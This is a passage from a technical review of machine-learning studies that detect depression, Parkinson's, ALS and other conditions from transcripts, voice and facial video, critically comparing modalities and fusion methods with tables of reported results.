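A is the accuracy the method would reach with unlimited data. Since α and β are negative, the second term lowers accuracy when n is small. The last term, w, is random. Its mean, ζ/√n, represents overfitting to the test data, and its standard deviation, c/√n, represents luck. The team publishes only if the result exceeds some threshold.

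The next table uses the values from one of their simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5) and adds an assumed publication threshold of 80% for illustration.

| | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| True average accuracy | 71.7% | 77.3% |
| Average observed accuracy, with overfitting | 78.0% | 78.8% |
| Average published accuracy, if only results above 80% appear | 85.0% | 80.9% |

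Published accuracy falls by four points as studies get larger, even though true accuracy rises by almost six. Small studies are more prone to overfitting and chance, and the ones with the luckiest results get published.

Saidi and colleagues used this model to estimate the true limit of accuracy from published results. Their estimate for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans was 88%, close to the 91% that a later study achieved with 85,721 samples. The method worked less well for autism, where they estimated 87% but a study with 1,026 people reported 75%.

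Another possible explanation, which Varoquaux notes, is that larger groups of patients may be more varied and therefore harder to classify. The pattern is less clear for depression. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies and found no significant link between sample size and accuracy. Fisher and colleagues' analysis of text models found none either. The studies in both analyses differed in many ways, which could have hidden a link.

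Maran and colleagues found that, across studies that tested several models, the highest accuracy in each study averaged 81% and the lowest averaged 66%. A paper that compares its best fusion model with an arbitrary text model could therefore report a large gain that comes mostly from the choice of model.

Sha and colleagues found no reliable signs of depression in Bridge2AI, a larger voice dataset with PHQ-9 results for 773 people. Their best simple classifier found 49% of the depressed people and wrongly flagged 41% of the others. Voice may still contain useful information, since these classifiers used only eleven basic acoustic measures. Abramenko and colleagues' voice model, which used a large pretrained encoder, did much better on a different large dataset.

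### Do the models work on other datasets?

A model may also learn features specific to one dataset, such as the interview script or the microphone. Keeping the participants in the training and test sets separate does not prevent this, because everyone in the dataset shares the same set-up. Testing on a separate dataset can reveal the problem, but only 12 of the 37 evaluations in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review used one.

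Ishikawa and Duke took two public systems that scored about 0.95 on their own datasets and tested them on other datasets without retraining. The first system uses only text, and its own dataset is CMDC, the Chinese interview corpus. It turns each question and answer into an embedding, estimates a probability of depression with logistic regression, and averages the probabilities for each person.

This system's F1 was 0.95 on CMDC, but its macro-F1 was 0.265 on 36 people from MODMA, another Chinese corpus. On PDCH, a set of 62 clinical consultations in Chinese, it scored between 0.127 and 0.446, depending on the cut-off for depression.

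Part of this collapse comes from the system's cut-off. Its macro-F1 of 0.265 on MODMA is what a model would get by putting everyone in the smaller class. Its AUROC on MODMA was 0.672, so it may still have ranked people somewhat better than chance, although 36 people are too few to be sure. A new cut-off might have improved its decisions on MODMA, but it would not have helped with the two stricter definitions of depression on PDCH, where the AUROC was below 0.5.

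The second system comes from ANDROIDS, the Italian corpus, and combines the predictions of a voice model and a text model. The combined predictions had a macro-F1 of 0.955 on ANDROIDS. The next table gives the AUROC on other datasets.

| Tested on | People | Voice | Text | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 78 | 0.768 | 0.288 | 0.630 |
| PDCH | 62 | 0.625 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| MODMA | 36 | 0.482 | 0.378 | 0.425 |
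| E-DAIC | 275 (274 for text) | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.524 |

The voice model transferred best to CMDC, where its AUROC has a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.89. Its macro-F1 was 0.647, while the text and fusion models both scored 0.400, the same as a model that labels everyone "not depressed". On E-DAIC, all three performed close to chance.

We can learn little from these results about whether voice generally transfers better than text. The text model uses an encoder trained on Italian, while the new transcripts were in Chinese or English, so its predictions could hardly have reflected what was said. The voice model did not depend on the words in the same way. Including the text model's nearly meaningless predictions then weakened fusion.

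The near-perfect scores on ANDROIDS may also depend on quirks of that dataset, since the interviewer's words alone almost completely separate patients from healthy participants. A fair comparison of how well text and voice transfer would need a text encoder that works in both languages, and neither system has one.

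## When do voice and face tell more than words?

Voice and face can predict better than words when people are not talking about their symptoms, or when an illness affects the muscles used for speech and facial expression. The clearest example is C-MIND, a Chinese depression dataset on which transcripts did far worse than voice or video, though the test set had only 34 people. Even in Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, words can predict about as well as simple voice measures.

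### Depression without questions about symptoms

Chen and colleagues recorded 86 people with major depression and 83 healthy controls at Yuquan Hospital, part of Tsinghua University. Each person did ten short speaking tests of three kinds:

- In the interview, they described the event that had made them angriest, the event that had meant most to them, and their favourite food, with 45 seconds for each.
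- In the picture task, they had 45 seconds each for a cat, a car accident and a spaceship.
- In the verbal fluency task, they listed four-legged animals, round fruits, vegetables, and cities with two-character names.

None of the tests included questions about symptoms or treatment. Chen and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on two sets of features for each modality. One set used eGeMAPS for the voice, OpenFace for the face and DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, for the transcript. The other used embeddings from Alibaba's large Qwen models. The table shows the average macro-F1 of the six classifiers, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

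| Input | Interview | Picture description | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, eGeMAPS | 84% (72–91) | 84% (69–94) | 80% (71–88) |
| Voice, Qwen | 68% (56–78) | 72% (68–79) | 75% (62–82) |
| Video, OpenFace | 72% (69–73) | 70% (65–75) | 71% (65–75) |
| Video, Qwen | 83% (77–85) | 84% (80–88) | 79% (67–85) |
| Transcript, DeBERTa | 56% (46–64) | 56% (49–66) | 58% (56–63) |
| Transcript, Qwen | 61% (58–65) | 64% (57–68) | 62% (54–76) |

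The groups were almost equal in size, so guessing would score about 50%. Many transcript models did little better. The best one scored 76% on the verbal fluency lists, but the other five classifiers averaged 59% with the same features. Language models prompted with the transcripts also did poorly, so the text classifiers were probably not the main problem.

### Why did the transcripts do so badly?

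C-MIND differs from DAIC-WOZ in several ways. In C-MIND, psychiatrists made the diagnoses, whereas DAIC-WOZ uses a questionnaire. The C-MIND participants spoke Chinese and produced an average of only 445 words in about two and a half minutes of speech. They talked about cats and vegetables, while DAIC-WOZ participants talked about sleep and therapy.

The topic is the most likely explanation. In Hu and colleagues' study, people in Taiwan also spoke Chinese, and for only about a minute, but they described their recent emotions and circumstances, and text predicted depression severity better than voice. The words of a short answer in Chinese can therefore be informative if the topic is right. The psychiatrists' diagnoses are a less likely cause, since the meta-analysis discussed earlier found that text models predicted labels from clinicians better than labels from questionnaires.

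The transcripts also left out a large difference in speaking speed. Depressed participants averaged 392 words in 172 seconds and controls 519 words in 125 seconds, or 2.3 and 4.2 words per second. The eGeMAPS features include the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, so a voice model can detect slow speech directly. Chen and colleagues explain the verbal fluency results similarly, as they expect depression to cause longer pauses, more hesitation and flatter intonation. Transcripts that included pause lengths, as in the dementia studies, might therefore have done much better.

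### Did fusion help?

Chen and colleagues also combined the modalities in a separate experiment that pooled results across the tasks. The table gives the mean macro-F1.

| Input | eGeMAPS, OpenFace and DeBERTa | Qwen features |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 68.2% | 66.1% |
| Voice | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Video | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Transcript and voice | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| Transcript and video | 75.0% | 78.4% |
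| Voice and video | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| All three | 75.4% | 71.1% |

Only four of the eight combinations scored higher than the better of their inputs, though the researchers conclude that fusion consistently improves performance. With Qwen features, voice and video together scored almost ten points below video alone. The highest score in the experiment, 80.4%, came from adding a recording of blood oxygen in the front of the brain to voice and video.

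On C-MIND, adding voice or video to the transcript always raised the score, but adding the transcript to the voice lowered it by 4.5 points with the first set of features and 5.0 with the second. The transcript was the weak input on this dataset, as voice and face usually are on E-DAIC. This fits the explanation that a weak input from any modality can lower the score by adding features to estimate.

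With the first set of features, text also trailed voice by only about five points in this experiment, compared with 23 to 29 points in the single-task results. The size of this gap evidently depends on how researchers build the classifier and combine the tasks.

### Could something else separate the groups?

The test set was a fifth of the participants, 17 depressed people and 17 controls. The best voice model, with a macro-F1 of 94.1%, classified 32 of the 34 correctly, missing two depressed people and misclassifying no controls. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 99%, without adjusting for its being the best of many models.

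Chen and colleagues averaged their results over repeated runs, but apparently tested on the same 34 people each time. For every classifier with no random element, the average accuracy matches a whole number of people classified correctly out of 34, which would be very unlikely if the test group had changed between runs. The repeated runs therefore did not show how much the scores would vary with other people.

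Voice's lead over text is also less certain than it looks. In the interview task, the average eGeMAPS voice model was correct for 29 people and the average Qwen transcript model for 21. If their errors were independent, the two would disagree on roughly 14 people, with voice correct for 11 and text for three, which gives a p-value of 0.057. The more convincing evidence is that eGeMAPS beat Qwen's transcript features in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other, although all 18 used the same people.

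Several differences between the groups could have helped the voice and video models:

- Age varied more among depressed people, with a standard deviation of 16.5 years compared with 10.9 for controls, although the averages were only a year apart. If ages were normally distributed, calling the youngest and oldest people depressed would be about 60% accurate. Age alone could therefore do about as well as many of the transcript models, but not as well as the best voice models.
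- Medication could affect speech and facial expression. Chen and colleagues do not report who was taking any, and patients in a psychiatric department are much more likely to be on sedatives or antidepressants than healthy volunteers.
- Recruitment took place through internal announcements. If many of the controls were hospital staff or students, they might have spoken faster because of their education or their comfort in the setting.

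Recording conditions are a smaller concern, because the researchers recorded everyone in the same kind of controlled room, with a studio microphone at a fixed distance of about 20 cm. But recruitment lasted more than two years, and if they recorded most patients and most controls at different times, a model could separate the groups by differences in the recordings rather than in the voices. The 60-decibel limit on background noise is also about as loud as a conversation. A simple check would be to train a model on only the silences, as Liu and colleagues did for dementia.

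The video results need a similar check. Qwen's vision model did 7 to 14 points better on average than OpenFace, which measures facial movement and gaze. Because Qwen's model processes the whole frame, some of that advantage could come from apparent age, clothing or lighting.

### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease impairs control of movement, including in the face and the muscles used in speech. People with the disease often speak with little change in pitch. A model could therefore detect the disease from voice or video even if the words contained no sign of it.

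In some tests, everyone says the same sentence, so the words can't help tell participants apart. *PARK* (2023) describes an online screening system for Parkinson's in which participants say "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", tap their fingers, and imitate a smile, disgust and surprise. With facial expressions alone, the system had an AUROC of 0.853 on data from 256 people with Parkinson's and 803 others.

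Movement tests can add information that speech lacks. In *Accessible, At-Home Detection of Parkinson's Disease via Multi-task Video Analysis* (2024), a speech task alone had an AUROC of 0.878 and finger tapping alone had 0.749. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.914, and adding a smile task raised it to 0.928. Accuracy rose less, from 85.1% for speech to 87.3% for all three tasks. Tapping was the weakest test, but it measures a different part of the body, so it can detect impairment in people whose speech is still normal.

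These two systems show that voice and movement are useful, but comparing them with words requires a task in which people choose what to say. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* (Plantinga, Cordelle and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with recordings of 208 patients and 52 controls from Quebec. Participants described a picture in French, English or both. They also held a vowel for as long as they could, a traditional test without words. The table gives the F1 scores for a test set of 32 people, half of them patients.

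| Input | Picture description | Held vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Best text encoder | 70.5% | – |
| Best hand-designed voice features | 65.9% | 59.2% |
| eGeMAPS | 53.7% | 50.5% |
| Whisper, small multilingual version | 80.8% | 55.5% |
| Whisper, small English-only version | 70.1% | 49.5% |
| HuBERT trained on general sounds | 67.2% | 67.5% |

Text did slightly better than the hand-designed voice features, even though Parkinson's is a movement disorder. The disease can also change a person's grammar and make it harder to find words, and a transcript preserves both effects. The eGeMAPS features, which did well on C-MIND, performed close to chance here.

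Whisper's encoder did best, about ten points ahead of text. On 32 people, that is only about three more correct predictions, and the researchers tried fourteen pretrained audio encoders but only two text encoders. Whisper's embeddings also contain information about words, not just sound. Plantinga and colleagues take the multilingual version's lead over the English-only one as evidence that language matters. The multilingual version also did better on the English recordings (75.3% compared with 65.9%), so understanding French doesn't fully explain its lead. But training on many languages may also make an encoder better at handling different voices and accents.

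Recording conditions are unlikely to explain these results, because everyone wore a headset microphone in a quiet room. Most patients had taken their usual medication, which the paper describes as having little effect on speech. The text score, however, relied on manual transcripts for 101 recordings, and fell to about 60% when the researchers used only automatic ones. The speech recogniser got 23.2% of patients' words wrong and 14.5% of controls'.

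Voice also contains information that specialists can miss. Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, asked clinicians to detect Parkinson's from audio alone. A system based on Whisper matched or beat them across five tasks, especially for younger patients, women and people with mild symptoms. Three of the tasks were holding a sound, repeating sentences and reading aloud, so participants' choice of words could not have helped detection.

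Other studies show that language remains useful in movement disorders. Crawford (2025), in *Linguistic changes in spontaneous speech for detecting Parkinson's disease*, detected Parkinson's with up to 78% accuracy from language alone. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* compared 39 people with Parkinson's and 39 with multiple system atrophy, a rarer disease that can look like Parkinson's. Six measures of vocabulary and grammar and two of sound distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.81. Slower articulation was the only change specific to multiple system atrophy, since speakers with Parkinson's articulated at a normal rate. Shorter sentences and longer pauses occurred in both groups.

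### When the label describes speech itself

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, which can slur speech and eventually make it impossible. *Towards Speech Impairment Prediction in German-Speaking Individuals with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2026) uses acoustic features to predict speech impairment. One of its labels is the score on the speech item of a standard ALS scale, from 0 (loss of useful speech) to 4 (normal speech).

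The recording therefore overlaps with the label, much as an interview about symptoms overlaps with the PHQ-8. Someone with slurred speech can still choose ordinary words, and a careful transcriber would remove most signs of the impairment. An automatic transcript might keep some of those signs as recognition errors. In principle, sound has a clear advantage here, but a study would need to test transcript, voice and face on the same people to measure it.

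The case for voice over text is weaker for emotions in people with ALS. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* classifies patients' reactions to their illness as proportionate, excessive or muted. It finds sentiment analysis and language models unreliable and proposes voice analysis instead. The paper also notes that the voice may indirectly indicate whether ALS has affected the muscles used for speaking and swallowing. A voice model could therefore be detecting muscle weakness rather than the patient's emotional reaction.

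Huntington's disease helps separate the effect of the illness from the effect of the label the model predicts. The disease impairs movement, thinking and mood, but Nguyen, Titeux and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to detect psychiatric symptoms*, predicted only the psychiatric symptoms. They recorded 89 people with the Huntington's gene giving six short stories or descriptions, and clinicians interviewed them to rate their symptoms. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of feature. LASER is a multilingual text encoder.

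| Symptom | Linguistic measures | LASER | Acoustic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Obsessive or compulsive behaviour | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Apathy | 0.60 | 0.61 | No better than chance |

None of the feature types detected irritability. Words did at least about as well as sound, even though the disease can affect speech production. This suggests that sound has the clearest advantage over words when the label concerns movement or speech, and that a patient's having a movement disorder is not enough to create that advantage.

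The evidence is modest because the 95% intervals for the depression scores are about 0.3 to 0.4 wide. The linguistic measures also included silence time, words per second and speech therapists' notes on distorted sounds and unusual intonation, so LASER, which used only the text, is the fairer comparison with sound. It did slightly worse than sound for depression but better for the other two symptoms.

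### Cancer patients

*Recognizing anxiety and depression in cancer patients* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference in performance between text, voice and video. The study used 1,049 samples from hospital patients in Wuhan, who read passages aloud and answered interview questions. The labels came from the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire.

| Input | AUROC |
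|---|---|
| Voice | 0.79 |
| Text | 0.77 |
| Video | 0.77 |
| Voice and text | 0.81 |
| All three, depression | 0.89 |
| All three, anxiety | 0.79 |

Adding video to voice and text raised the AUROC for depression by 0.08, an unusually large gain for a model that already performed reasonably well. Patients may have said little about their feelings but shown more in their faces, especially since they read a set text for part of the recording.

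However, the equal scores for text and video may refer to different labels, because the video network predicted anxiety while the voice and text models predicted depression. The reported accuracy, precision and recall could occur together only if about half of the test samples were positive for depression, but only 17% of the samples in the dataset were. Xu and colleagues do not describe balancing the test set or how they divided the samples between training and testing, and they report no confidence intervals.

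They hope that voice and face will reveal distress that patients hide because of stigma, but questionnaire labels cannot test this.

### An interview with Tina

Cohen, Richter and colleagues found in *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization* (2023) that the best modality depended on the condition. A virtual interviewer called Tina held 73 sessions with 68 people. She asked about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain, and encouraged people to talk for at least a minute on each topic. The table gives the AUROC with its 95% interval.

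| Input | Depression (15 positive sessions) | Anxiety (21) | Suicide risk (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.64 (0.51–0.78) | 0.53 (0.37–0.69) | 0.56 (0.42–0.70) |
| Face | – | 0.57 (0.43–0.71) | 0.62 (0.49–0.76) |
| Text | 0.54 (0.37–0.70) | 0.52 (0.36–0.67) | 0.65 (0.52–0.78) |
| Best fusion | 0.70 (0.56–0.84) | 0.71 (0.59–0.83) | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) |

Text did best for suicide risk and was close to chance for the other two conditions. The five topics came from an interview designed to detect suicide risk, which fits the idea that words help most when the questions match the label. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment*, the review discussed earlier, also describes a study in which adding words from interviews to acoustic features raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

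But the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily change with another 68 people. The text model was also weak by current standards. It counted words, giving more weight to those that appeared in few interviews, and had no pretraining. For depression, it used 450 word features with only 15 positive sessions to learn from, and one of its ten strongest signs of depression was a person's name.

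The voice and face models used far fewer features, and some of those features had a plausible clinical meaning. People who screened positive for depression paused more and varied their pitch less when they talked about fear. Those with anxiety moved their lips more slowly. The study has no facial result for depression because only one facial measure differed significantly between the groups, and the researchers required at least five.

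Fusion did better than any input alone, even for anxiety, where each of the three was near chance. The inputs may have carried complementary information, but selection probably also raised the fusion scores. Cohen and colleagues reported the best of several combinations and fusion rules, and used the whole dataset to choose the number of features for each model.

### Predicting improvement from voice diaries

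*Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth* (Ku, Wong and colleagues, 2026) predicted how depression would change instead of whether someone had it. For a week, 68 young adults in Hong Kong recorded diary entries twice a day about their mood, guilt, anxiety and physical symptoms. Trained researchers rated their depression before and after.

Models that combined words and sound had AUROCs of up to 0.86 for improvement and 0.88 for remission. They outperformed the best models that used only one of the two, even though the diary questions covered symptoms directly. A person's words may describe how they feel now but not indicate how quickly they will recover.

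However, the combined models also received each person's initial depression score, which was informative by itself. Of the 55 people who began with mild symptoms, 34 went into remission, compared with only two of the 13 who began with moderate or severe symptoms. Ku and colleagues also tried twelve kinds of classifier on 68 people, so the highest results probably overstate how well the models perform.

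### Do larger samples favour voice?

In one of the larger studies of cognitive decline, models that used only speech embeddings consistently did better than models that used only text. *Layer-Aware Early Fusion of Acoustic and Linguistic Embeddings for Cognitive Status Classification* (Novotny, Moro-Velázquez and Mekyska, 2026) used recordings of 1,629 speakers from DementiaBank, an archive that includes the Pitt corpus, to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or demented.

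Early fusion helped most when the speech embeddings came from layers that mainly encode sound, perhaps because embeddings from later layers already contain much of what the transcript adds. Late fusion improved calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual share of people with the condition.

Voice's lead could also have causes other than the number of speakers. An archive contains recordings from different projects, and a speech model can learn which project a recording came from. If some projects recorded mostly patients, recognizing the project would help the model predict the diagnosis. The silence test on the Pitt recordings shows how strong such a shortcut can be. *CAtCh* also found a significant advantage for acoustic features, and suggests that measures of English grammar and word use may work less well in a diverse group of speakers.

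For depression, voice and text performed similarly in the large samples of Abramenko and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, while Rutowski and colleagues found that voice needed more labelled answers than text to reach the same AUROC. These results suggest that the gap between voice and text narrows as the number of labels grows. The evidence is not conclusive, partly because the short answers about everyday topics in Abramenko and colleagues' study put text at a disadvantage.

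### What do these cases have in common?

The topic of the recording is the best-supported explanation for when voice and face are more informative than words. Text did badly when people described cats and vegetables on C-MIND, and did best with Tina's questions when the label was suicide risk. Words cannot help when everyone reads the same sentence. Ku and colleagues' diaries are a partial exception, since sound apparently added something even though people talked about their symptoms.

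The advantage of sound and video over text also depends on what the label measures. Sound has a natural advantage for slurred speech, and video for slow or reduced movement. The advantage is smaller for Parkinson's as a whole, because the disease also affects language, and it mostly disappears for psychiatric symptoms in Huntington's disease.

There is less evidence that it matters who assigns the label. Psychiatrists diagnosed the C-MIND participants, but Xu and colleagues found that voice did slightly better than text with questionnaire labels, and sound had no clear lead in Huntington's disease even with clinicians' ratings as labels. C-MIND could provide a better test because its participants also completed self-rating scales, which Chen and colleagues have not yet used for prediction. Training the same models on those scores would show whether text predicts better when the label is a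 self-report and the recordings stay the same.

Voice can outperform text without thousands of participants. On C-MIND, data from about 100 people was enough to train voice models that did so, using only 88 hand-designed measures. The difference in speaking speed was so large that a model could learn it from few examples. Larger samples should matter more when the signs in the voice are subtle, or when the model has to learn them without hand-designed measures.

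## How can audio and video be added without losing accuracy?

Researchers can limit the harm from a weak voice or face model by training it separately from the text model and giving its predictions little weight. This needs few labelled participants, but it may not improve results, and it lowered the test score in one DAIC-WOZ experiment. Other methods keep a text-only output, protect the strongest modality during fusion, or slow its training. Some of them clearly improved accuracy on humour, sarcasm or emotion data, but their developers did not test them on diagnoses or symptom scores.

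### Averaging separate predictions

The simplest method is late fusion with frozen encoders, whose pretrained weights stay as they are. Researchers train only a small classifier for each modality and average the predicted probabilities:

$$p = w\,p_{\text{text}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{voice}}$$

*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* used this method on 180 DAIC-WOZ interviews, 102 of them for training. The text classifier had about a thousand weights to learn, the voice classifier had about half a million, and the classifier for the timing of turns had only 25. To fuse two modalities, the researchers used the 33 development interviews to choose just two more values, the averaging weight w (in steps of 0.1) and a new cut-off.

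| Input | Macro-F1, development | Macro-F1, test (45 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.690 | 0.631 |
| Voice | 0.673 | 0.545 |
| Turn timing | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| Text and voice, equal weights | 0.646 | 0.525 |
| Text and voice, 0.8 on text | 0.700 | 0.568 |
| Text and timing, equal weights | 0.738 | 0.650 |
| Text and timing, 0.3 on text | 0.804 | 0.669 |

Adding voice lowered the test score, even with a weight of only 0.2. Adding timing raised it by 0.038, but this is weak evidence of a benefit. Timing corrected ten of the text-only model's wrong decisions but made eight of its correct ones wrong, so the model was right about only two more people.

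Using 240 timing measures instead of 24 did not improve results on the development interviews.

A short calculation shows why equal weights are risky. Suppose that the text and voice models estimate severity without bias, that their errors have standard deviations σₜ and σᵥ, and that the errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the averaged error is

$$w^2\sigma_t^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_v^2 + 2w(1-w)\,\rho\,\sigma_t\sigma_v$$

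Giving the voice model a little weight reduces this variance only if ρ is below σₜ/σᵥ. If the voice model's errors are twice as large as the text model's, the correlation must be below 0.5. Equal weights would help only if the correlation were below −0.25, meaning the two models tended to err in opposite directions. The best weight depends on how the two models' errors are correlated, which is hard to estimate from 33 people.

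Averaging has worked better elsewhere. *TRI-DEP* searched for weights in steps of 0.05 and reached a macro-F1 of 0.839 with speech and text, compared with 0.809 for speech, its best single input. Weber and colleagues, whose fusion model did much better than their weak text model, averaged the outputs and then fitted a logistic regression to make the result a better-calibrated probability.

More complex fusion has not clearly outperformed simpler fusion on small interview datasets. When Tang and colleagues replaced the attention between modalities in SIGMA with attention inside each one, the CCC changed by at most 0.004. Abramenko and colleagues raised the AUROC for depression from 0.747 with text alone to 0.774 by fine-tuning text and voice encoders together, but they had data from more than 23,000 people to train on.

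### Keeping a text-only output

A fusion network can also have a second output that uses only the text. Bekhouche, Telli and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* to detect whether people have conflicting feelings or are reluctant to commit to a decision. They used 1,427 videos of 300 people in Canada, averaging 27 seconds each. They trained on 778 of the videos and kept each person's videos in the same part of the split.

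The fused output uses embeddings of the face, voice and transcript, plus the absolute difference between each pair of embeddings. These differences are meant to capture conflicts, such as a cheerful sentence said with a tense face. Training minimises the average of two losses:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{fused}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The text loss keeps the text features useful by themselves, even if the fused part of the network starts to memorise faces and voices. For a new video, the system blends the two probabilities:

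$$p = 0.6\,p_{\text{text}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{fused}}$$

If the text output is 0.8 and the fused output is 0.3, the result is 0.6.

| Output used on the 525 test videos | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fused only | 0.649 |
| Equal blend | 0.689 |
| Blend with 0.6 on text | 0.690 |
| Text only | 0.700 |

The 4.1-point gain reported in the abstract is the blend's improvement over the fused output. The blend scored one point lower than text alone. The researchers had chosen the blending weight on 124 validation videos, where a model with all three inputs scored higher than text alone (0.746 versus 0.737).

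Fusion also balanced the errors better on the validation videos. The text model found ambivalence too often, with an F1 of 0.804 for videos that had it and 0.670 for videos that did not. With all three inputs, the scores were 0.777 and 0.716. In a clinic, fewer false alarms could be worth a small loss of accuracy, but the paper reports this improvement only for the validation set.

On the ambivalence task, the transcript alone matched or beat fusion, even though 42.6% of the cues that annotators marked were mismatches between face and language, which should make the task well suited to fusion.

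The text encoder seems to matter a great deal. *Solution for 10th Competition on Ambivalence/Hesitancy (AH) Video Recognition Challenge* (Souza, Freire and colleagues, 2026) used 1,132 videos from the same collection and a general BERT model, whereas Bekhouche and colleagues' text encoder had already learned to recognise 27 emotion categories. Text scored 0.590 on the test set, voice 0.614 and fusion between 0.660 and 0.681. Fusion gained much more than in Bekhouche and colleagues' system, but from a weaker starting point, and it still scored below that system's text output. The two test sets differ in size, so this last comparison is only approximate.

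### Shielding the strongest modality

In many fusion networks, attention changes the text representation to take account of the voice and face. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, argue that this can damage the most useful input. Their method, inverted asymmetric fusion (IAF), prevents such changes:

1. Train a model on each modality and find the one with the highest validation accuracy.
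2. Train the weaker models to imitate the strongest model's outputs and internal features as well as to predict the labels. This is called distillation.
3. Pass the strongest modality through fusion unchanged, with its original classifier frozen. Let the weaker modalities use attention to draw on the others.
4. Add up the modalities' predictions, using weights that a small network calculates for each example.

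The encoders stay frozen throughout. The dementia system LAPE protects its text features in a similar way.

Kenneth and colleagues tested IAF on three datasets. MultiHuSE has 2,407 videos in five humour styles, UR-FUNNY has 16,514 excerpts from TED talks, and MUStARD has 690 sitcom lines labelled as sarcastic or not. On MUStARD, voice and video predict sarcasm better than text does, so IAF shields both.

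| Accuracy | Best single input | Early fusion | Late fusion | Two-way attention | IAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHuSE, first video encoder | 74.9% (text) | 64.3% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| MultiHuSE, second video encoder | 74.9% (text) | 76.3% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| UR-FUNNY | 65.2% (text) | 65.2% | 64.2% | 68.9% | 70.7% |
| MUStARD | 78.1% (voice) | 79.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

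Late fusion did worse than text alone in three of the four rows, so training models separately does not always preserve accuracy. IAF did best in every row, although its lead over two-way attention on MUStARD was less than one point and not statistically significant.

The paper's largest reported gain for IAF, 8.25 points on UR-FUNNY, is over a text model without distillation. Over the distilled text model in the table, the gain is 5.5 points, or 4.5 when averaged over five random starts. Distillation also accounts for much of the improvement on MultiHuSE, where IAF with the second video encoder but without distillation scored 75.9%, only one point above text alone.

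The evidence that ordinary attention damages the text representation is less direct. When the researchers passed the text representation from a two-way attention model to the original text classifier, accuracy fell from 74.9% to about 56%. They acknowledge that the representation may still have contained the information in a form that the original classifier could not use.

Choosing which modality to shield would be harder with clinical data, because in a development set of 35 people a modality could easily score highest by chance. A wrong choice would shield the weaker modality and its classifier from correction.

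### Slowing the strongest modality

*MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains all the encoders together but slows learning from the modality the network relies on most. This gives the weaker encoder time to improve, which addresses the greedy learning described earlier.

A model trained with MILES has an output for each modality as well as a joint output. After every pass through the training data, MILES calculates a version of Wu and colleagues' conditional utilisation rate for each modality. This version compares the accuracy of the joint output with that of the other modality's own output, rather than blocking a modality. Suppose joint accuracy is 70%, text accuracy is 66% and voice accuracy is 42%. The rate for text is then (70 − 42)/70, or 0.40, and the rate for voice is (70 − 66)/70, or 0.06. If the two rates differ by more than a set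 limit, such as 0.2, MILES multiplies the text encoder's learning rate by a factor such as 0.5 for the next pass.

The next table gives accuracy, except for film genres, where the measure is F1.

| Dataset | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | MILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, acted emotions | 61.9 (voice) | 62.6 | 75.1 |
| S-MNIST, written and spoken digits | 99.0 (image) | 98.4 | 99.8 |
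| LUMA, pictured and spoken objects | 97.2 (voice) | 98.2 | 99.7 |
| MM-IMDb, film genres | 64.4 (text) | 63.3 | 65.1 |

The large gain from MILES came on CREMA-D, where voice and video were about equally good. On MM-IMDb, the only dataset with text, MILES improved on text alone by 0.7 points. MILES also adds a separate loss for each modality, which accounts for part of its effect. On LUMA, using those losses without any slowing gave 98.7%.

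MILES is poorly suited to a dataset of a hundred people. It trains whole encoders, and the smallest training set in the paper has 5,210 clips, nearly 50 times the number of training participants in DAIC-WOZ. The researchers also tried 80 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, which is too many to compare reliably with DAIC-WOZ's 35 development participants.

### Does fusion help when a recording is noisy or incomplete?

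Fusion could still be useful without higher accuracy, for example if the transcript is missing or full of errors. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* makes this argument using 405 interview records from DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. Its system predicts five levels of depression and three of PTSD. The system joins 1,536 features before a single classifier, which is early fusion, although the paper calls it late fusion.

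| Input | Depression, boosted trees | Depression, logistic regression | PTSD, boosted trees | PTSD, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.2% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Voice | 82.8% | 75.8% | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Face | 41.3% | 40.8% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Voice and face | 83.0% | 45.8% | 81.9% | 49.1% |
| All three | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.4% | 77.8% |

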